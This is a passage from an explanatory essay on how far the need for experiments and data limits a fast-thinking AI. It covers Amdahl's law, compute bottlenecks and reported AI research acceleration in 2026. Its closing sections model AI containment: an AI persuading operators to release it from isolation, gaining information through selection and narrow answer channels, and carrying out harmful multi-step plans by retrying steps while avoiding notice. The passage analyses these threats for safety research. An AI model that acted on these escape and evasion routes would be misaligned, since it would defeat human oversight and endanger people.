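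Three frames are the fewest that can show acceleration. If the apple is at heights *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, its acceleration is *x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁ per frame squared. But a path with constant acceleration fits any three heights, so three frames can't show whether the acceleration is constant. Similarly, the grower who tested her fertiliser at two levels couldn't tell whether its effect followed a straight line, because a straight line fits any two points.

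The computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the frames do not contain the information. Under Newton's law, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move toward each other. If they were half a metre apart, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a light breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls on it. Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kg and a delicate balance shielded from draughts to measure such a force. Someone who knew nothing of the Earth's mass could explain the falling apple more simply, for example by supposing that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. The pictures in titotal's essay were generated by software that contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

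General relativity is further out of reach. Its prediction for an apple falling one metre differs from Newton's by at most about a billionth of a metre. If a webcam can locate the apple to within a millimetre, then by the noise rule it would take more than 10 trillion falls to detect the difference. Even then, an observer could explain the difference equally well by supposing that the Earth is very slightly heavier.

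titotal attacks a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, since Yudkowsky said only that the reasoner would think of the theory. But thinking of a theory is of little use to an agent whose data can't raise it above its many rivals. titotal also grants that no real AI would be so starved of data. One that can read the internet can look up relativity.

### Known laws that are too costly to solve

titotal's other objection is that an agent may know the laws of physics and still be unable to calculate what they imply. The example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs. In principle, anyone can calculate it from the Schrödinger equation, which physicists have known since 1926.

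Simulating electrons is difficult because every electron affects every other. Suppose a physicist describes each electron's position with a grid of ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so describing their joint state takes 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. A cheap one, LDA, treats each electron as though it moved through a uniform cloud of the others. A better one, GW, describes their interaction more carefully. The cost of LDA grows as the cube of the number of electrons and that of GW as the fourth power. If LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons, and the two methods differ only in how they scale, the times are:

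| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gives a band gap less than half the true size. In a 2006 comparison, the most careful version of GW was wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Better methods will reduce these errors, but nobody has shown how far. A laboratory with a sample of the material can shine light on it and measure the gap directly. So an experiment can be worth running even when the agent has all the information it needs to calculate the answer, because the measurement takes fewer resources than the calculation.

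Simulation is still useful for deciding what to test. If a rough calculation rules out 90% of 10,000 candidate materials, the laboratory has 1,000 left to make. Errors of 10% matter little at that stage, as long as the calculation doesn't rule out the best materials.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, Kelly (2008) argues that nobody, however clever, could discover how the human body works by reading everything published about it. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that even a perfect simulation of a cell would have to be checked against real cells, which grow at their own pace.

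Kelly mocked a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and orders custom-made proteins by email. Part of this has since happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. This supports Yudkowsky's view that people leave a lot of information in their data unused. It also supports Kelly, because AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. And a protein's shape doesn't fully determine what it will do inside a living body.

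### Missing facts and hard sums

If someone has three siblings and says only that the first is male and the second female, no intelligence can deduce the sex of the third. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, contrasts this with the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map contains all the information needed, but there are about 10³⁷² routes through 200 cities, far too many to check one by one.

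Good methods for finding the shortest route don't check every possible route one by one. In 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter. A better method can sometimes remove a limit on computation, but only more data can reveal a fact that can't be worked out from the existing data.

Cryptography has both kinds of protection. RSA encryption uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes, as 3,233 is the product of 53 and 61. Anyone who sees the product has all the information needed to find the primes, and only the amount of calculation required protects them. A one-time pad combines the message with a random key of the same length, used only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would have produced the same encrypted text, so the text carries no information about the message's content and no computer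 can break it.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. These results are strong reasons not to rely on the difficulty of a calculation to stop an AI. But in these problems, the available information was enough to determine the answer. Definitions determine the answer to a mathematical question, and an algorithm and its public key determine the secret key. Success at such problems is no evidence that an AI can deduce a fact that its data leave open, such as which impurities are in a particular piece of silicon.

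### Ways to need fewer experiments

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. One page of its online supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, grants that even a very fast thinker must sometimes wait for results, but lists several ways to wait less. The noise rule helps show which of them reduce the number of measurements and which only save time. For example, the chemist needs about 270 runs of each of two catalysts to tell which is better. With one reactor and an hour per run, she needs about 540 hours.

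She might reuse old data. If earlier notebooks contain 540 suitable runs, she needs no new ones. But if her predecessor used one catalyst every winter and the other every summer, the notebooks have the same problem as the coffee diary, because she can't separate the effect of the catalyst from the effect of the season.

She might find a faster test. If it takes six minutes but has twice the noise, she needs four times as many runs, or 2,160, which take 216 hours and still save time overall. If the quick test has more than about 3.2 times the noise, it is slower overall. It may also measure something slightly different, such as the yield after the first few minutes, and more runs won't correct that. The supplement also describes a hypothetical bacterium that makes many drugs from a single order and responds to radio signals. It might greatly speed up later tests, but developing it would take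 experiments too.

With 540 reactors in parallel, she would finish in an hour but would still need all 540 measurements. An agent that runs tests at the same time also can't use early results to choose later tests. The engineer who found a bracket's breaking load with ten tests in sequence could reach the same precision in two rounds of 31 tests or one round of 1,023.

Combining tests can reduce the number of measurements. Suppose the chemist wants to know whether each of seven additives raises the yield by a point. Testing them separately takes 270 runs with each additive and 270 with none, or 2,160 in total. She could instead do 540 runs and add each additive to a random half of them. Every run then counts towards all seven comparisons, and software can separate the effects. This works well when the effects add up. If some additives work only in certain combinations, she needs more runs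 to find those combinations.

The last suggestion is to build something that works whatever the answer is. A laptop charger that accepts 100 to 240 volts works in almost every country, so a traveller doesn't have to find out the local voltage. An agent with such a design can skip the experiment, but only if the true answer is among those the design allows for. Six unknowns with ten possible answers each make a million combinations, which is manageable only if separate parts of the design can deal with each unknown.

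The supplement's example of such a design is GPS, whose satellites it describes, not quite accurately, as having one clock that followed Einstein's theory and one that didn't. A test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction for relativity that engineers could switch on. They first ran it uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained about 38 microseconds a day, close to Einstein's prediction, and then switched the correction on. Building for both answers let them launch before they had the result, but they still ran the experiment.

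### What Einstein already had to work with

The supplement's main example is general relativity. By its count, eight years passed before astronomers tested the theory on new data, by measuring how the Sun bent starlight during the eclipse of 1919. The supplement argues that the wait delayed nothing, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit.

Mercury's orbit slowly turns. Newton's theory, even with the pull of the other planets included, leaves about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century unexplained, roughly a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's theory gives that figure with nothing he could adjust to fit it. Bayes' rule doesn't depend on when an observation was made, so the supplement is right that old data can count for as much as new, provided nobody shaped the theory to match them.

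But a convincing explanation of old data can be wrong. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune within a degree of where he said it would be. He later used much the same reasoning to explain Mercury's orbit by a planet that came to be called Vulcan, which doesn't exist. People had to look through telescopes to learn which conclusion was true.

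Einstein also made mistakes before he reached the final theory. The supplement's figure of eight years fits only if we count from 1911, when he predicted half the correct bending of starlight. He completed the theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had applied an earlier version to Mercury and got 18 arcseconds instead of 43. The old observations of Mercury therefore tested both versions, as an experiment would have, and only the final one matched them.

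Those observations had taken great effort to collect. They included more than a century of precise astronomy, experiments on the speed of light, and Loránd Eötvös's measurements showing that different materials fall at the same rate to within about one part in 20 million. Einstein needed very little new data because other people had already run the right experiments.

Researchers could test how much a machine would get from the same evidence by training one only on text from before 1915. Telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge doesn't reliably work, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026). Talkie, one of the largest models trained only on old text, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. That cutoff is too late for this test because the text would include relativity itself, and an earlier one would leave less text to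 learn from.

### Robots that practise in simulation

Robots provide some of the best evidence that simulation can replace practice in the real world. In 2019 OpenAI used simulation alone to train a program to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, giving it the equivalent of thousands of years of practice. Nobody knew the real hand's exact friction and other properties, so OpenAI varied them at random in the simulation to teach the program to cope with a range of possibilities. The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles. The program still had to learn about the particular hand it was controlling. In simulated tests, it slowed down when OpenAI wiped its memory, then sped up over the next few moves as it gathered that information.

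A small amount of real data can make a simulation much more useful. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that their racing drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots after training in a simulator corrected with measurements from real flights. But a change in the lighting could make Swift fail, and unlike human pilots, it had not learned to recover from a crash.

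Both simulators were based on well-understood mechanics, and their designers could measure the parts they had got wrong, but nobody has comparable equations for people.

### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Language models can nevertheless predict the results of many social experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' by this measure. The correlation reflects how well GPT-4 ranked the effects, but the model systematically overestimated their size.

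Newer models can predict the size of an effect fairly well. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

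Vivalt also estimated how large the forecast errors would be without the chance variation in the trials. By that measure, a forecast from GPT-6 Astra is about as accurate as a trial with 140 people in each group. But most effects are small, so always guessing zero is as accurate as a trial with about 50 per group. An experimenter can also improve accuracy by adding participants, whereas an AI gains almost nothing by repeating a forecast. When Vivalt asked GPT-6 Astra the same questions again, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.99, so they contained nearly the same mistakes.

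Polling shows this limit more clearly. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested a system that simulates voters. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, whereas the same increase in randomly chosen real people would cut the sampling error by more than two-thirds. The study comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, but Pew Research Center also found that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly, especially among Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*).

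Models can also simulate people's answers realistically while misjudging what would change those answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. Three small, older models matched individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about 9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for the regressions. In the real data, the correlation between people's beliefs about climate change and whether they acted was only 0.11. One model exaggerated this link, with a correlation of 0.39 in its simulated answers. Giving the models examples of real answers made their simulated people more realistic but usually made the estimated effects less accurate.

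Small changes to a familiar question can also make models' answers less like people's. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, and the models' ratings then matched people's less closely. Training on data from more experiments helps. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on 2.9 million responses that other researchers had collected from more than 400,000 people in 210 studies. The model's predictions for studies it hadn't seen came 26% closer to people's actual answers.

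Forecasts can still replace many experiments if they show when they are likely to be wrong. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75–83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors. An AI could therefore rely on its forecast where the range is narrow, and run experiments only where the range is wide and the answer would change its plan.

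## How much does waiting for experiments slow a fast-thinking AI?

Suppose a chemist spends 80 days of a 100-day project thinking, planning and writing, and the other 20 waiting for experiments to finish. An AI that thinks ten times as fast needs 8 days for the first part but still waits 20, so it takes 28 days. At a hundred times her speed, it takes 20.8 days. Even if it thought infinitely fast, it would take 20 days, so faster thinking can speed up the project at most fivefold.

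Programmers call this rule Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point about computers in 1967. If waiting takes up a share *w* of the original time, and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* is, the result never exceeds 1/*w*.

The AI that thinks a hundred times as fast spends 96% of the project waiting. Doubling its thinking speed would save about ten hours, while running a fifth fewer experiments would save four days. A very fast AI therefore gains most by needing fewer experiments, running them faster or running several at once.

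### What parallel tests can shorten

If the 20 days of waiting consist of 20 one-day experiments that don't depend on one another, an AI with 20 sets of equipment can do them all in a day, which raises the limit on the speed-up from fivefold to a hundredfold. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, extra equipment doesn't help and the limit stays at fivefold. If the experiments come in four rounds of five, with each round depending on the one before, the waiting takes four days and the limit is 25-fold. The limit therefore depends on the longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last.

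An agent can sometimes shorten the chain by running more tests at once, as the engineer could by breaking 1,023 brackets together instead of ten one after another. But some steps take a fixed amount of time, however many tests run at once. Measuring how many patients survive for five years takes five years, and breeding ten generations of mice takes about two years.

Waiting delays each answer, but it doesn't have to reduce the number of answers per year. The AI that thinks a hundred times as fast spends only 0.8 days thinking about each project, so with enough laboratories it could stay busy by running 26 projects at once.

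### Amodei's estimate for biology

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks how much AI could speed up science. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He names five things that would still slow them down: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to matter a lot at first and less later, as the AIs find ways around some of them.

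Amodei predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which is about a tenfold speed-up. Amdahl's law implies that this is possible only if the remaining waiting takes at most a tenth of the original time. If biologists now spend half their time waiting, AIs would have to cut that waiting at least fivefold. Amodei thinks better tools and many parallel experiments would achieve much of this reduction. He also argues that clinical trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. The noise rule implies that a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients.

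Critics say that Amodei underrates superintelligence. Human brains are all similar in size and power use, yet some scientists discover far more than others from the same data. It would be surprising if extra intelligence stopped helping just above the level of the best scientists. Some critics add that once the laws of physics are known, experiments mostly save computation. But nobody could work out from those laws alone which proteins a dog's cells make.

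The criticism is more convincing about how many experiments are needed than about how long each one takes. A superintelligence might need five rounds of tests where people need fifty. If each round takes a year, it would still need five years.

### Where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a slower pace. They separate progress in AI methods from the work of turning those methods into useful products and getting people to adopt them. They argue that this work takes many years where mistakes can hurt people, because developers learn what goes wrong only by using a system on real cases, and they have to begin with a few. They cite a program from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but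 missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

Self-driving cars show how long such testing can take. People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles for each death on the road. To be 95% confident that a new car is no deadlier, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years. Ten thousand cars would take about seven weeks, but the company would have to put them all on public roads before knowing whether they were safe.

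This limit applies only to an agent that cares about the harm or answers to someone who does. A reckless AI could skip the small first trials, but it would still want its plans to work and would have less evidence that they would.

### How easily can researchers replace computing power?

AI research is the best-measured case. Most of its experiments run on computers, and a researcher who tests a training idea on a small model often has a result within hours or days. The main constraint is computing power, and people disagree about whether many fast AI researchers could make up for a shortage of it.

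Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power. The elasticity is 2 if laboratories respond by using about 20% more computing power per researcher, and 0.5 if they use about 5% more. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are useful only in a fixed proportion, like bicycle frames and wheels. In the standard model, when computing power is fixed, an elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on progress however many researchers there are, while an elasticity above 1 does not.

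Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity in two ways from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite results. The elasticity was 2.58 when they treated computing power as the input, so researchers could easily replace it. It was −0.10 when they treated the input as the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

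The two estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper while the largest models grew. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger, an experiment 1% of the size of that run costs ten times as much. Laboratories bought far more computing power per researcher over the period. If the price is measured per calculation, this looks like replacing expensive people with cheap computing power. If it is measured per experiment of a fixed size relative to the largest run, it looks like paying for experiments the laboratories couldn't do without.

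Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, each for one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. Better data may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they divide up their computing power.

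### Does the bottleneck arrive late?

The answer matters most for a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and keep accelerating progress without new chips. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argued that a shortage of computing power could end such an explosion early. It said nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for workers and equipment in American manufacturing. With that value, Epoch AI expected the explosion to end before software became ten times as efficient.

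Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the elasticity is probably higher in AI research, between about 0.83 and 1. Suppose that computing power stays fixed, and that at the start researchers and computing power matter equally. If σ is the elasticity, *r* = (σ − 1)/σ, and research labour grows by a factor *L*, progress becomes

((1 + *L*ʳ)/2)^(1/*r*)

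times as fast. When the elasticity is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of *L*. The formula gives these speed-ups:

| Growth in research labour | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.0 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 32 | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the bottleneck makes little difference, and all three columns are close together. With a thousand times the labour, progress in the middle column is only a third as fast as in the last, so the bottleneck may begin to matter somewhat earlier than Davidson suggests. But progress ten times faster would still be an enormous change.

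Davidson expects a higher elasticity in AI research than in factories for several reasons. Economists' estimates come from cases where the ratio of workers to equipment changed by about a factor of two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, while AIs would become smarter and faster as well. Researchers can learn from small experiments, stop failing experiments early and design better ones. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can also run twice as many experiments on a model of a given ability.

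A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that more efficient software doesn't increase their number. Davidson replies that this number fell considerably over the previous decade and that progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, and against the assumption behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because laboratories also hired many more researchers during those years, which could have offset the fall in large experiments.

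Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year.

### What happened inside the laboratories in 2026

More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

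Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks.

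A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, because they are only one input. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it in four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on both software and the computing power used to train it. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
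2. Better software takes both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally and the elasticity is 1, doubling the pace takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed keeps growing.
4. After several months of this, researchers would need to be working about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with the estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, calls the estimate very uncertain. If it is right, researchers work ten times as fast but models improve only twice as fast, because the need for computing power already cancels most of the benefit.

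Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. Counting this extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Tadepalli's formula, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Ten times the labour alone would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times both would make it ten times as fast. On this account, experiments still limit the rate of progress, and Anthropic has been spending money on computing power to run more of them.

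### What the forecasters concluded

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They now all think that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

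Most of their simpler methods extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic, and give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Extending a trend can't reveal a bottleneck that hasn't yet begun to slow progress. Some theoretical models can't either. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of it would stop the acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this computing power, along with human labour and data, and explains how a shortage of any of them could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

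Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In a debate on November 27 with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil said they mainly disagreed about how far AIs could get with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that the feedback would produce a huge acceleration within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is much sooner than Erdil predicted in an April 2025 interview with Patel, when Erdil expected human-level AI to take three decades.

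### Do the forecasts carry over to biology and manufacturing?

The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 depend on experiments that run on computers, as does the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that AI research suits automation because it has quick measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He says AI is still worse than people at almost everything else, but expects better learning methods to change that, because a method developed for one task often works on many.

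Better AI would help biologists choose experiments, but it would not give them the advantages that Davidson sees in AI research. A small training run often predicts how a large one will turn out, whereas about nine in ten drugs that look promising enough to enter human trials fail. More efficient software also means the next AI experiment needs less compute, while cells divide no faster when biologists understand them better. Davidson makes a similar point about a washing machine factory, which has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment and gains less from improving each step. If those advantages are why AI research can escape the bottleneck, factories are less likely to escape it.

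Suppose a drug takes four years to find, half of them spent thinking, and then six years to test on people. Infinitely fast thinking would reduce the total from ten years to eight. AI could help much more by choosing better drugs to test. If half the drugs passed instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, though each would still take eight years. Doctors could shorten the trials if an early sign, such as a blood test result after six months, reliably predicted who would survive for five years. But somebody would first have to follow patients for five years to learn whether it did.

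## Does the need for experiments help to contain an AI?

Someone who says that missing data would hold an AI in check may mean any of three things:

- An isolated AI could not learn enough to be dangerous.
- An AI with access to the world could not predict events well enough to control them.
- An AI would have to run experiments, which would give people a chance to notice and refuse.

These claims can be true or false separately. For example, an AI might already know enough to be dangerous but still need a laboratory that people can stop it from using.

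### Can anyone seal an AI off completely?

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered how developers might isolate an AI. They would build it inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak out, watch how it behaved, and then decide whether to give it access to the real world. Chalmers called this a "leakproof singularity" and argued that it is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them, and as soon as they observe it, what they see can change what they do. If the AI can talk to its developers, it can also try to persuade them to let it out, perhaps by offering to cure diseases.

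Chalmers concluded that information must not leak into the simulation either. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), an account of one of his talks, explains that observers must be able to see into the simulation without the AI seeing their reactions. Otherwise the AI could treat each reaction as the result of an experiment and learn how to influence them.

This condition is hard to meet even if nobody sends the AI a message. Suppose the developers run 1,024 versions of an AI and build the next generation from the one they like best. Their choice passes on up to 10 bits of information about what they like, and after 100 generations the total could reach 1,000 bits. Chalmers adds that the design of the simulated world would contain hints about its designers.

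Today's language models fail the condition even before they are isolated, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. Chalmers thought that an AI far more intelligent than people could work out much of human psychology from such texts and use it to escape. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, AI changed many people's minds by text alone but left many others unmoved, which supports only a weaker claim. Still, an isolated AI might need to persuade only one person who can let it out, and it might have months to do so.

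Chalmers nevertheless recommended isolation for early systems that are not yet far beyond human ability. Isolation would give developers time to study the systems, and developers could slow down the computer if they needed longer.

Isolating an AI keeps it from learning facts that nobody has recorded, such as which of ten untested alloys will crack first. But it can still discover some dangerous knowledge without a laboratory, like the weaknesses that AI models found in cryptography.

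### How much can a few answers reveal?

An isolated AI can learn something useful through a channel that carries only 33 bits. Suppose its operators let it ask only yes-or-no questions. If every answer is correct and every question halves the remaining possibilities, 33 answers are enough to single out one person among the world's 8 billion, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion.

Real answers carry much less information:

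- Few questions split the possibilities evenly. If only 1% of people fit a description, asking whether the target fits it brings 0.08 bits on average.
- Answers overlap. Someone who knows that a person lives in Japan learns little from hearing that the person speaks Japanese.
- Some answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong at random, the AI needs at least 62 answers, and if 40% are wrong, it needs more than 1,100.
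- The person answering may not know.

The AI also needs a register of everyone alive to search. Without one, its 33 answers would describe somebody in detail but not include a name or address.

Written replies carry more information. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English text contains roughly one bit per letter, so a 50-word reply contains about 200 bits. But what the operator knows matters more than how much the replies can carry. An operator who doesn't know which alloy will crack can write to the AI all day without giving it any information on that question. If the operator agrees to test the alloys, however, the AI can run experiments through the operator.

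### Which harmful plans need a long forecast?

AI Impacts describes a story people sometimes tell about superintelligence. An AI says something to its operator, who uses a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories building the means to kill everyone. Chaos makes such a plan impossible, but AI Impacts grants that few people's worries about AI depend on stories like this.

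The plan fails because the AI acts once and then can't correct what happens. A plan that depends on a particular stranger making a particular decision on a certain day next year has the same problem. Other plans allow correction along the way. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each attempt at a step works 80% of the time. The chance that all 20 work the first time is about 1%. But if the AI can see when a step has failed and try again, it will finish after an average of 25 attempts in total, without predicting more than one step ahead.

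An agent can often gain money or an audience this way. The online platforms described earlier increased their revenue by running thousands of small tests, even though their experts could rarely predict the results.

Causing damage may also take less foresight than doing something useful, since many different outcomes count as damage. Staying in control is harder, because an AI running a country for years, for example, would have to keep measuring what was happening and correcting its mistakes.

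### What happens when people notice failures?

The 20-step plan is certain to succeed only if failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that each failure might alert someone who then stops the plan:

| Chance that a failure leads someone to stop the plan | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 5% | 78% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 100% | 1% |

An AI that nobody is watching can make up for poor forecasts by trying again. The more closely people watch an AI, the fewer attempts it is likely to get, and the more it has to know in advance. Unpredictability therefore restrains an AI most when people are likely to notice its failures and are able to act on them.

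Better preparation would help the AI. If it could raise its chance of success at each step from 80% to 99%, the whole plan would work 82% of the time, even if a single failure would end it. It might prepare by reasoning from existing data, or by running earlier experiments that look harmless.

### Experiments that an agent can't survive

Some experiments destroy the agent that runs them. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that explores widely enough will eventually run such an experiment if it keeps having the opportunity. Much of the earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from every mistake.

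The theorem concerns agents that act, receive rewards and try to earn as much as possible. It makes two main assumptions:

- The agent is asymptotically optimal. In every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it is in.
- In the real environment, nothing the agent can do would earn it nearly the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the "No Heaven" assumption.

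The proof has two steps. The first is that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it gives up on a button after 1,000 disappointing presses. In some possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but press 1,001 would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that is optimal in every environment has to allow for that possibility, so it must press again. The same argument applies after every later press.

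An agent that keeps trying things will try some that could destroy it. If an action has at least one chance in 1,000 of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. It can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because an advanced agent that is free to act in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself. An agent caught in a trap still counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

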